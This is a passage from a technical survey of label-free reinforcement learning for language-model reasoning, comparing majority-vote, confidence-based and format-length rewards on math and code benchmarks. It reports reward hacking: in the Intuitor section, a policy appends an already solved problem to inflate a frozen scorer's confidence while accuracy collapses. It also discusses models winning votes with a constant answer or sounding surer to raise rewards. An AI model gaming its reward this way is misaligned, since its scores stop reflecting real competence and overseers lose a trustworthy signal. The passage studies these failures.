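In the earlier group, the three 10s get 3/8 and every other rollout gets 1/8. GRPO then normalizes these values to +1.29 and −0.77, the same advantages as under a majority vote. EMPO's advantages differ only when a second answer is also common. If four rollouts end in 10, three in 12 and one in 7, a majority vote gives advantages of +1 to the 10s and −1 to the rest. EMPO gives +0.77 to the 10s, −0.26 to the 12s and −2.32 to the 7, so it penalizes a common minority answer much less.

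EMPO also skips questions with very high entropy, because their majority answer is unreliable, and questions with very low entropy, because more training on them risks overconfidence. For mathematics, text-matching rules group the answers into clusters. For open questions in subjects such as physics and economics, a separate model with 1.5 billion parameters checks whether two answers mean the same thing. That model is never given the correct answer, but it brings in ability from outside the policy.

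EMPO trains and tests on different questions. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 30.7% to 48.1%, while GRPO with labels reached 46.8%. On MMLU-Pro, EMPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 32.1% to 50.1%, and training with labels raised it to 54.5%. However, without either kind of training, the same model scored 46.8% when its prompt included five worked examples. The 3B model scored 35.3% with this prompt and 34.1% with EMPO. Much of the MMLU-Pro gain therefore seems achievable with a better prompt alone.

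CoVo (for consistency and volatility) looks at the reasoning as well as the final answer. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, start from the observation that correct reasoning tends to head towards its answer early and stay there. They cut a response into $T$ steps and measure, before each step, how probable the policy finds each of the final answers in the group. This gives two numbers:

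- Consistency is the share of these points at which the response's own final answer is the most probable.
- Volatility is the position of the last point at which another answer was more probable, divided by $T$.

Suppose a response has ten such points, numbered 0 to 9, and a rival answer leads at points 0, 1, 2 and 6. The response's consistency and volatility are then both 0.6. On MATH-500, volatility averaged 0.27 for correct responses and 0.82 for incorrect ones, so it helps distinguish the two.

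The reward combines the two numbers over all $n$ responses with the same final answer:

$$r=\frac1n\left\lVert\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Con}_i\,\big(\cos \mathrm{Vol}_i,\ \sin \mathrm{Vol}_i\big)\right\rVert .$$

A further bonus encourages less predictable reasoning. If every volatility in the group rises by the same amount, all the arrows in the formula turn together and the length of their sum stays the same. For a single response, the reward is just its consistency. Volatility therefore lowers the reward only when it differs within the group.

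Zhang, Yao and colleagues designed CoVo to keep a model from winning every majority vote by answering "0" to every question. During training, CoVo's reward stayed accurate for longer than a majority vote did. But the protection is incomplete, because a response that favoured 0 from its first step would still have perfect consistency. CoVo's accuracy on MATH-500 was only 0.2 to 0.4 points higher than TTRL's for three models, a difference of one or two problems out of 500.

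### Wrong by chance or wrong by conviction

There are two possible explanations for the wrong vote in the group with three 10s and one 12. The policy's most common answer overall may be 12, and this sample was unlucky, which Wang and colleagues call finite-rollout variation. Or its most common answer may be 10, which they call population-majority bias.

Their analysis assumes only two possible answers. Let $\rho$ be the probability that one rollout is correct and $m$ the number of rollouts. Let $B$ be 1 if the policy's more likely answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let $V$ be the chance that the sampled majority differs from that answer. The probability of a wrong pseudo-label is then

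$$U=B+(1-2B)V,\qquad V\le e^{-2m(\rho-1/2)^2}.$$

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the policy gives the correct one 60% of the time. A vote of 17 rollouts gives the wrong label in about 20% of cases, and a vote of 65 in about 5%. If the policy is right only 40% of the time, 17 rollouts give the wrong label in about 80% of cases and 65 rollouts in about 95%. A larger vote makes the policy's most likely answer more likely to win, whether or not that answer is correct. With many possible answers, the correct one can win with far less than half the votes, so the threshold of one half applies only when there are two.

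In Wang and colleagues' experiments, raising the number of rollouts from 16 to 32 and 64 made the pseudo-labels steadier. But a biased policy can produce a wrong majority that looks just as confident as a right one, and Wang and colleagues conclude that this kind of error generally can't be detected without outside information. Training on the wrong labels can also reinforce the error until the model collapses, as happened to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025.

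Their own method therefore deals only with chance. It trains on preference pairs and updates more cautiously when the majority is weak. In 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, it matched or beat the best of three other label-free methods. They report results from the end of every run rather than from its best checkpoint. Some of the results for ordinary voting are bad. For example, TTRL lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro from 39.5% to 10.9%.

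### Attempts to overrule the majority

Other researchers try to correct the majority answer when it is wrong. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several approaches, including checks with external tools, votes weighted by confidence, problems chosen by difficulty, and a verifier that trains alongside the policy. It objects that these approaches treat label errors as fixed, although the errors can get worse during training. Another group of methods has the model look at the problem again under different conditions.

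*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) pairs each problem with a rephrased version and takes a vote on both. The majority answer to the rephrased problem becomes the pseudo-label for the original, and vice versa. If most responses to the rephrased problem end in 12, the single correct rollout in the earlier group gets an advantage of +2.65 instead of −0.77. This works when the wording caused the mistake, but a model that lacks the mathematics will probably make the same mistake on both versions.

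A second version of Co-rewarding leaves the question unchanged and takes the votes from a slowly changing copy of the policy, which averages the policy's past and present parameters. A sudden shift in the policy therefore affects the labels only gradually. A third version combines the first two.

After training on the MATH problems, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 79.8% on MATH-500 with ordinary voting, between 80.8% and 81.4% with the three versions of Co-rewarding, and 82.6% with labels. On AIME, all three versions did slightly worse than ordinary voting. The paper highlights GSM8K, where Co-rewarding reached up to 94.0% and clearly beat training with labels. But it reports only 27.8% for the untrained model, while Du and colleagues measured 88.3% for the same model. The difference probably comes from the prompt or from how the program extracts answers, so the GSM8K result is weak evidence of better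 reasoning.

Later comparisons are mixed. When Wang and colleagues trained on test questions, the rephrasing method beat TTRL in two of 30 settings and lost in 23. When Du and colleagues trained on separate problems, the two methods tied on Qwen3-8B-Base, with an average of 50.2% over eight benchmarks, but rephrasing did better on Llama-3.2-3B, with 30.6% against 27.8%. Du and colleagues used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to rephrase the questions, so their version had some outside help.

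Self-Harmony, which Ru Wang and colleagues proposed in 2025, also rephrases the question, but it looks for an answer with support under both wordings. If $p_0(a)$ and $p_1(a)$ are the shares of responses that give answer $a$ in the two votes, the pseudo-label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean,

$$S(a)=\frac{2\,p_0(a)\,p_1(a)}{p_0(a)+p_1(a)}.$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two shares, and an answer missing from either vote scores zero. Du and colleagues object that rephrasing often changes what a question means, with "catastrophic consequences" for the label. They did not test Self-Harmony because its code was not public, so this is a criticism of the design, not an experimental result.

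Their own method, Dual Consensus Reinforcement Learning (DCRL), applies the same formula to two votes on an unchanged question. The policy first votes as usual. A temporary copy of it then takes one training step that makes its most confident tokens less likely, votes again, and is discarded. The idea is that a correct answer should survive this disturbance better than a popular mistake.

For the group with three 10s and one 12, suppose the altered copy gives 12 four times out of eight and 10 once. The score of 12 is $2(0.125)(0.5)/0.625=0.2$ and the score of 10 is $2(0.375)(0.125)/0.5=0.1875$, so 12 becomes the pseudo-label. DCRL gives 12 a reward of 1, and gives the original majority answer, 10, a reward of 0.5 in case the second vote is wrong. The advantages are +1.98 for the 12, +0.54 for each 10 and −0.90 for the others. When agreement in the first vote averages half or less, as it does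 here, the update uses only the original responses. Above that level, it also uses the copy's responses.

With separate training problems, DCRL averaged 50.9% on Qwen3-8B-Base, compared with 50.2% for TTRL and 53.5% for labelled GRPO. On Llama-3.2-3B it averaged 31.4%, compared with 27.8% for TTRL and 31.5% for labelled GRPO. The second vote may not account for most of the gain. When Du and colleagues replaced the harmonic mean with an ordinary majority vote on Qwen3-8B-Base, the average over five benchmarks fell only from 56.3% to 56.0%. Using the altered copy's responses in every update lowered it to 53.4%. They also acknowledge that DCRL does little to correct errors when both votes produce the same wrong answer.

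Self-reflective TTRL departs furthest from majority voting, because it ignores how many votes an answer has. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Wu, Tan and colleagues take one response for each distinct answer, have the model summarize its main steps, and ask the model to choose the most plausible candidate. In the running example, 12 would be represented by one response, as would 10, 7, 8, 9 and 5. On AIME 2024, this method raised Qwen3-8B from 29.1% to 55.8%. That is 9.1 points more than standard TTRL, or about three more problems out of thirty. The method needs a model that can recognize a correct solution it rarely produces. Xiong and colleagues' results on self-correction suggest that this is hard, although choosing among rival solutions may be easier than judging one alone.

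## Can a model's confidence serve as its reward?

A majority vote works only when a program can match answers across responses, which is hard for code and open-ended writing. A confidence reward needs no such comparison because it scores each response separately, using the probabilities the language model assigns to every possible next token as it writes.

In May and June 2025, several groups proposed using a model's confidence as its reward. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Intuitor, which rewards a quantity called self-certainty. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed rewarding low entropy; the latter's method is called RENT. *Confidence Is All You Need* (Li,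 Skripkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced reinforcement learning via self-confidence (RLSC), which rewards the probability of the whole response.

### From token probabilities to a score

Take a response $y$ of $T$ tokens to a problem $x$. At position $t$ the model gives each token $v$ in its vocabulary a probability $p_t(v)$, and $y_t$ is the token it actually writes. The entropy at that position, $H(p_t)=-\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$, is low when one token has nearly all the probability. If $N$ is the size of the vocabulary and $U$ the uniform distribution over it, the four rewards are:

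- Token-level entropy: $-\frac1T\sum_t H(p_t)$.
- Self-certainty: $\frac1T\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(U\,\Vert\,p_t)=-\frac{1}{TN}\sum_t\sum_v\log\big(N\,p_t(v)\big)$.
- Trajectory-level entropy: $\sum_t\log p_t(y_t)$, the log probability of the whole response.
- Sequence probability: $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$, the probability itself.

RENT uses the first formula. Agarwal and colleagues test the first and third, but without dividing the first by $T$.

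Suppose the vocabulary had only four tokens, with probabilities 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. The entropy is $-0.85\log 0.85-3(0.05\log 0.05)\approx 0.59$, and the self-certainty is $\frac14\big[\log\frac{0.25}{0.85}+3\log\frac{0.25}{0.05}\big]\approx 0.90$. A flat distribution has the highest possible entropy and no self-certainty:

| Next-token probabilities | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
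| 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0.50, 0.498, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.71 | 2.42 |

The third row shows that the two measures can disagree. The model is split almost evenly between two tokens, so its entropy is higher than in the first row, but its self-certainty is also far higher. Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight, however unlikely the model is to write it. Qwen2.5 has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so its self-certainty depends mostly on how little probability it gives to tokens it would almost never use.

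### Why length matters

A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, each of which is at most 1, so adding tokens can only lower it. If every token has probability 0.9, a 20-token response has a probability of about 12%, and a 200-token response has a probability of less than one in a billion. A reward based on the product or its logarithm therefore favours short responses, even when each token in a longer response is just as probable.

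Dividing the log probability by the length removes this bias but introduces one toward predictable text. Both responses now score −0.105. But if the short response continues with 180 tokens that each have probability 0.99, its score improves to −0.020, even if the added text is worthless.

Zhao and colleagues observed both effects. With the plain log probability as the reward, Qwen2.5-3B's responses quickly became shorter and its accuracy fell. With the length-normalized version, Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote overly long responses and training became unstable.

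Self-certainty is also an average, and it can go wrong in the same way. In one run, a frozen copy of the original model computed the self-certainty scores. After about 100 updates, the policy had learned to append an extra, already solved problem to its answer, which raised the score while accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen in a matching run where the current policy computed the scores, so Intuitor uses the current policy.

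### Intuitor on mathematics and code

Intuitor replaces the correctness reward in GRPO with self-certainty. Two responses almost never have exactly the same self-certainty, so a group of only wrong answers still produces non-zero advantages, and training makes the more confident wrong answers more likely.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, sampling seven responses per problem. They also trained it with labelled GRPO and with a majority-vote reward, using the same settings. CRUXEval-O, in the last column, tests whether a model can predict the output of a short Python function.

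| Training of Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| GRPO with labels | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Intuitor | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |
| Intuitor on programming problems | 74.3% | 57.2% | 15.3% | 41.1% |

On mathematics, Intuitor performed almost as well as training with labels. It learned faster at first, reaching 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH-500 after ten updates. Both scores are slightly above its final ones, so the other 48 updates did not improve its scores on these two tests.

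The transfer to code is the more striking result, because the model was trained only on mathematics. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Intuitor rewards explanations that are easy for the model to follow, and the trained model did tend to reason in words before writing a program. Some of the difference is simply that, in their examples, the untrained model and the one trained with labels sometimes returned the prompt's placeholder, "YOUR CODE HERE", instead of a program.

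Intuitor's advantage on code also depends on the settings. Without the KL penalty, Intuitor scored 8.1% on LiveCodeBench, below the untrained model. The advantage mostly disappears on larger models. Qwen2.5-7B reached 19.0% with Intuitor and 20.0% with labels, while Qwen2.5-14B reached 30.0% with Intuitor and 29.6% with labels. The larger models also needed a simpler prompt and a lower learning rate, because with the original setup they answered one problem and then started on an unrelated one.

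Gains were smaller outside the Qwen family. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 43.6% to 47.6% on MATH-500, compared with 49.4% for labelled GRPO. Its base version stayed near zero.

Confidence may be more useful as a warm-up than as a replacement for labels. One pass of Intuitor followed by one pass of labelled GRPO brought Qwen2.5-3B to 67.2% on MATH-500, while two passes of labelled GRPO brought it to 64.4%. Averaging the confidence-based and label-based advantages in a single run gave 63.2%.

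### Entropy minimization with and without reinforcement learning

Agarwal and colleagues compare two ways of lowering entropy. In the reinforcement-learning version, the policy writes four responses to each prompt, and training makes the lower-entropy ones more likely. In the fine-tuning version, it writes one response, and training directly lowers the entropy at each position in that response. The fine-tuning version needed about a thirteenth of the computation.

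They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 mathematics prompts and Eurus-2-7B-SFT on 25,000 programming prompts. One of their labelled baselines is RLOO, which compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the other rollouts in its group.

| Training | Mathematics (five tests) | Code (two tests) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 22.3% |
| GRPO with labels | 42.1% | 25.4% |
| RLOO with labels | 43.9% | 27.5% |
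| Entropy fine-tuning | 40.2% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, trajectory-level entropy | 41.6% | 26.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, token-level entropy | 42.9% | 27.0% |

Without labels, both reinforcement-learning versions roughly matched the labelled methods. But Agarwal and colleagues used a validation set to decide when to stop these runs, which matters because the reward can start to do harm.

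The results on Llama were much weaker. Labelled RLOO raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 40.6% to 52.0% on MATH-500, while the three entropy methods reached between 41.0% and 42.2%. Lowering the entropy of each next-token distribution during generation, without any training, gave 43.0%, so training for confidence had no advantage over it on this model.

RENT reports gains on six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. Like TTRL, it trains on the test questions without their answers, except on GSM8K, which has a separate training set. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH-500 and from 11.0% to 27.0% on AIME 2024.

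Prabhudesai and colleagues also trained each model with a reward that only checked whether the answer was in the required format. This raised the same model to 77.4% on MATH-500 and 15.6% on AIME, so formatting explains only part of RENT's gain there. On GSM8K, however, RENT beat the format reward for only three of the six models, and its lead was more than one point only for Mistral (49.2% against 39.3%). GSM8K is easy for most of these models, but it is the only benchmark in the comparison with new questions.

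RENT averaged 57.7% over five benchmarks, compared with 55.9% for majority voting and 55.5% for Intuitor, two other label-free rewards. Its lead over majority voting came entirely from AIME, which has 30 problems. On the other four benchmarks, majority voting averaged 65.6% and RENT 65.4%.

### RLSC and the probability of a whole response

Li and colleagues derive their reward from majority voting. If two responses are sampled independently, the chance that they are identical is

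$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

which is also the expected sequence probability. Raising it concentrates the policy on its most likely response, much as voting concentrates it on its most likely answer. But the two are not equivalent. Two correct solutions with different wording agree in a vote, while RLSC treats them as competitors.

The training consisted of only 10 or 20 updates on the AIME 2024 questions, with 16 responses to each question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 13.3% to 26.7% on AIME 2024, from 51.4% to 72.6% on MATH-500 and from 10.7% to 32.4% on Minerva Math, a set of university-level problems. The AIME gain is only four more problems, and the model was trained on those questions. The MATH-500 and Minerva questions were new to it, but Li and colleagues did not compare the method with labelled training. They also write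 that, before this training, the model "often fails to function properly" in this test. For example, when asked for the distance between two points, it answered 10 without any working and then wrote about document formatting.

It is also unclear how much the confidence score contributed. Li and colleagues recommend a version of the loss that adds a constant such as 0.1 to each response's probability:

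$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_y\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)+0.1\big)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$, a frozen copy of the policy, supplies the samples and their weights. A response of 300 tokens, each with probability 0.97, has a total probability of about 0.0001. That is negligible next to 0.1, so long responses all get almost the same weight whether or not the model is confident in them.

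### Base models and instruction-tuned models

The most direct comparison of these rewards is by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*. They trained several Qwen models on MATH and measured accuracy every 20 updates. An instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow requests, while a base model has not. These are some of their MATH-500 results:

| Model | Reward | Start | 20 updates | 40 updates | 80 updates |
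|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-certainty | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Self-certainty | 58.7% | 62.1% | 57.1% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Token-level entropy | 58.7% | 72.0% | 74.8% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Self-certainty | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Self-certainty | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Token-level entropy | 63.6% | 61.9% | 52.4% | collapsed |

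The general models improved briefly, and those trained with self-certainty then fell below their starting point. The mathematics model kept improving, and the instruction-tuned model got worse from the start.

Much of the early gain came from formatting. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B reached the right answer on 291 of the MATH-500 problems but lost credit for 31 of them because of the format. After 20 updates, it was right on 289 and lost credit for only one, so its measured score rose although the number of correct answers stayed level. After 40 updates, it was right on 261, and its measured score had fallen too. (The paper's text gives 235 instead of 261, apparently because two totals in its table are swapped.)

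One of their examples shows the same pattern in the reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B had to find the remainder of a polynomial division, which is −13x + 3. Before training, the model found it but kept rechecking until it reached the length limit. After 40 updates with the token-level entropy reward, it gave the correct answer and stopped. After 80 updates, it added the coefficients incorrectly, did not check its work, and answered −5x + 3.

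Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between models to their initial entropy. To test this, they averaged the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions and trained each mixture with self-certainty as the reward. Mixtures with an initial entropy of 0.49 or more improved clearly, and those at 0.44 or below improved little or not at all. This fits their explanation, but mixing in more of the instruction-tuned model probably also improves formatting, which would leave less for training to fix.

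Their conclusion about instruction-tuned models is too broad. Their tables cover only one such model, while Intuitor helped Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and RENT helped all six of its models. The Qwen3 models they call base models have probably had reasoning training already, since even before training with the confidence reward these models score up to 50% on AIME 2025 and write long solutions that check their own steps. Whether a confidence reward helps seems to depend more on how much the model can still gain from answering more decisively than on whether it is a base model.

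### Using a second model's confidence

A reward based on the policy's own confidence will reinforce its confident mistakes. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, take the probabilities from a different model instead. The policy writes a response, and a frozen second model, the verifier, reads it without writing anything. The reward for each token is

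$$r_t=\log\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the verifier and $y_{<t}$ is the response so far. Tokens that the verifier finds likely score higher. GRPO then compares the responses position by position, so different parts of one response can get different advantages.

Gorbett and Shirazi tested this on general requests, not on mathematics or code. They trained models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, using a larger Gemma model as the verifier, and had two other language models judge pairs of responses. The trained models won 52.5% to 71.4% of comparisons with their untrained versions. The highest figure was for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which won 58.0% when trained with RENT instead. The paper describes the method as matching DPO, but its model won only 44.0% of direct comparisons with a DPO-trained version.

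Using a second model as the verifier helps. Qwen2.5-0.5B won 63.0% of comparisons with the untrained model when it served as its own verifier, and 70.0% when trained with the best Gemma verifier. It still won 55.8% with a verifier that had random weights.

Using a separate verifier breaks the direct link between the policy's confidence and its reward, but it exposes the policy to the verifier's errors. If both models make the same error, the reward will still favour it. The method also resembles distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, because maximizing the reward moves the policy towards text the verifier would write. This is useful when a better model is available, but much less useful for training the strongest model.

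A policy could learn to exploit a frozen verifier, as it did the frozen scorer in the Intuitor experiments. Gorbett and Shirazi saw no such exploitation, but they did not test long training runs.

### When does confidence track correctness?

All these methods assume that a model is more often right when it is more confident. He et al. conclude that intrinsic rewards work when this assumption holds for the initial model and fail badly when it doesn't. But checking whether it holds for a particular model and subject requires labelled answers.

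There is some evidence in mathematics that confidence tracks correctness. Zhao and colleagues found that correct responses to MATH-500 problems had significantly higher self-certainty than incorrect ones, both after training with Intuitor and after training with GRPO on labelled answers. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that confidence was most strongly linked to accuracy in the last few tokens of a response and only weakly linked in the early ones. An average over the whole response therefore includes many tokens whose confidence has little to do with whether the answer is right.

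Entropy minimization helps less on some other tasks. Agarwal and colleagues tried it on a task where the model predicts a person's values from statements about them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score rose only from 65.9% to between 66.0% and 66.3%.

Training can also weaken the link between confidence and correctness. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that reasoning models' confidence estimates become more accurate as their reasoning unfolds, mainly because they explore alternatives and backtrack. Entropy minimization seems to discourage this. Zhang and colleagues found that words such as "but", "wait" and "maybe" became less frequent in all four models they tracked. The wording itself may also affect confidence, so a policy might raise its reward by sounding surer. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) links changes in confidence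 to confidence-related phrases in the reasoning and finds that length does not explain these changes.

A gain in accuracy does not prove that the assumption holds. Entropy minimization was used earlier in image recognition, where low-entropy predictions are more often correct. But *The Entropy Enigma* (2024) found that it improved a classifier even when the training images included only those the classifier had initially got wrong. In language models, *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial gains from a single unlabelled example and about ten updates, which is too little training to teach much mathematics. The opposite objective can also work. Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* investigates an earlier finding that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved by 27.4% on MATH-500 when the training only encouraged higher entropy.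 If training this model to be less confident can also improve it, its improvement under a confidence reward is weak evidence that confidence identified the right answers.

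## Can format and length stand in for correctness?

Confidence rewards helped partly by making models finish their solutions and put the answer where the grader checks for it. Xin and colleagues reward this directly, with a format reward that checks whether the final answer is in the required form and a length reward that depends only on the number of tokens in the response. Neither reward depends on the problem, so a response with the same format and length that solved a different problem would score just as well.

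### The format check and the length curve

The prompt includes an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a LaTeX command that draws a box around an expression. A program looks for the box and tests whether its contents parse as mathematics. The format reward $R_f$ is 1 if they do, as with `\boxed{\frac{3}{2}}`, and 0 if they don't, as with an empty box or `\boxed{x +* 2}`.

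For the length reward, let $L$ be the length of the response, $L_{\max}$ the limit and $x=L/L_{\max}$. The parameter $p$ sets the ideal length as a share of the limit:

$$R_l=\begin{cases}1-\left(1-\dfrac{x}{p}\right)^2 & \text{if } x\le p,\\[2ex] 1-2\left(\dfrac{x-p}{1-p}\right)^2 & \text{if } x>p.\end{cases}$$

The total is $R_f+R_l$ if the format is right and $\min(0,\,R_f+R_l)$ if it is wrong, so a badly formatted response never gains from having a good length. With a limit of 3,072 tokens and the default $p=0.5$, the rewards are:

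| Length in tokens | Length reward | Total with a valid box | Total without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 1,536 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3,072 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Suppose one response to the question about the divisors of 360 takes 768 tokens and ends in the correct answer, 24, while another takes 1,536 tokens and ends in 6. The wrong response gets the higher reward. The method can help only if well-formatted responses of medium length are right more often than others. That is plausible near the token limit, because a response that runs out of tokens usually doesn't state an answer.

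### Results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B

Xin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a set of about 17,000 contest problems, and compared the two rewards with training on labels:

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | AMC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 50.8% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Format only | 26.7% | 72.6% | 55.4% | 51.6% |
| Format and length | 33.3% | 76.8% | 60.2% | 56.8% |
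| Labels | 26.7% | 74.6% | 57.8% | 53.0% |

The format reward worked as well as the labels for the first 15 updates, which accounted for about 85% of the total improvement. After that, accuracy under the format reward hardly changed, as one would expect from GRPO, because a problem provides no learning signal once all eight rollouts have a valid box. The length reward still provides a signal because the rollouts differ in length.

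Responses became shorter during the first 30 updates under all three rewards. With the length reward they later grew again, and words such as "wait" and "check" became more common, especially on hard problems. Some of the extra text was useless. On a problem about two dog walkers, the model kept writing that it would solve the equation again and then repeated the same steps.

The format-length reward beat the labels by 3.8 points on average. But this average weights AIME, where one problem is worth 3.3 points, as heavily as MATH-500, which has 500 problems. When Xin and colleagues trained on the 7,500 MATH problems instead, the format-length reward again had the higher average, 55.7% against 52.1%, but its lead came entirely from four AIME problems. The two rewards tied on MATH-500, and labels did better on AMC.

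All these scores come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. This makes scores easier to repeat but gives only one answer per problem. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models with 20 random seeds each and found that AIME 2024 scores could vary by up to 15 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs.

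The labelled baseline may also be weak. Xin and colleagues tested Oat-Zero-7B, a version of the same model that another group had trained with labels, and it averaged 60.0%. Its training differed in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it shows that training with labels can score above 53.0%.

### Other models

| Model | Before training | Format only | Format and length | Labels |
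|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1% | 41.0% | 43.5% | 43.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2% | 62.6% | 62.7% | 64.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (OctoThinker) | 18.7% | 30.4% | 35.7% | 38.7% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6% | 27.7% | 31.8% | 32.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3% | 13.2% | 13.7% | 13.1% |

The Llama model had an extra stage of training before these experiments, so it is not the ordinary Llama 3.1. Even so, it gained only 11.7 points from format alone, compared with 20 from labels. Mathstral, a Mistral model, gained 4.1 points from format and 9.3 from labels.

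Mathstral and Llama provide better evidence for the length reward than Qwen does. Adding it raised Mathstral's MATH-500 score from 52.0% to 62.8%, a difference of 54 problems, and Llama's from 59.0% to 64.6%. DeepSeek's results are harder to interpret because it started at 1.0% on MATH-500, which suggests that it could hardly use the prompt.

Xin and colleagues report that their reward achieves more than 90% of the performance of labelled training. This figure compares final scores, so it includes what the model could do before training. Before training, the 72B model already scored 87% of what it scored after labelled training. The format-length reward produced 78% of the improvement that labelled training did on the 72B model, 85% on Llama and 88% on Mathstral.

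### New tests and code

Qwen2.5 may have seen some older benchmarks during its original training, so Xin and colleagues also tested the 7B model on AIME 2025 and on two other sets they considered uncontaminated:

| Training | AIME 2025 | Minerva Math | LiveMathBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| Format only | 16.7% | 16.2% | 11.0% |
| Format and length | 23.3% | 23.2% | 10.0% |
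| Labels | 16.7% | 17.3% | 15.0% |

The improvement is therefore not limited to problems the model might have memorized. It is less clear which reward is best, because the format-length reward leads by two problems on AIME 2025 and by about six points on Minerva, but trails the label-based reward by five points on LiveMathBench.

They then tested models trained only on mathematics on three code benchmarks and on GPQA. Here they used $p=0.8$, which favours longer responses. The format-length model averaged 47.5%, against 42.7% for the format-only model, 37.8% for the label-trained model and 36.2% before training. Nearly all of its lead over the label-trained model comes from CRUXEval-O, where the model predicts a Python function's output. It scored 57.6% there, while the label-trained model scored 20.9%, below the untrained model's 27.5%. On HumanEval+, which tests writing programs, the format-length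 model stayed at the untrained score of 52.4%, while the format-only model reached 62.2%. Predicting a program's output requires following it line by line, so writing longer solutions may help more with that than with writing code.

### How much of this is presentation?

The starting score of 50.8% on MATH-500 understates what Qwen2.5-Math-7B can do. Xin and colleagues tested it with Qwen's chat template, which wraps the question in an instruction and markers for each speaker. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the same model, without further training, both with the template and with the question alone. It scored 50.6% with the template and 69.0% without it, using greedy decoding and a limit of 3,000 tokens. Format training raised the score to 72.6%, so removing the template achieved most of that gain. The two results are closer for the 1.5B model,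 which scored 61.8% without the template and 63.0% after format training. Liu and colleagues suspect that these models saw plain question-and-answer text during their original training.

The gain from format training also depends on how answers are sampled. When Xin and colleagues sampled with some randomness, the untrained 7B model scored 61.7% on MATH-500, compared with 70.1% after format training and 74.0% after training with labels. Format training therefore added 8.4 points, compared with 21.8 under greedy decoding. In the same test, ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own correctly formatted responses reached 71.3%, so this part of the improvement doesn't need reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on correct worked solutions from the dataset lowered accuracy to 51.3%.

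Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for the same effect inside a model. They compared the internal activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct before and after reinforcement learning, and found that the patterns that had grown stronger mostly corresponded to paragraph breaks, mathematical delimiters and the starts of new steps. They then added these patterns to the original model as it generated text. When they counted only correct answers in the required wrapper, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. Accuracy changed much less when they counted correct answers with or without the wrapper. This is fairly direct evidence that early training can raise a score by making answers readable to the grader.

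### How format and length rewards fail

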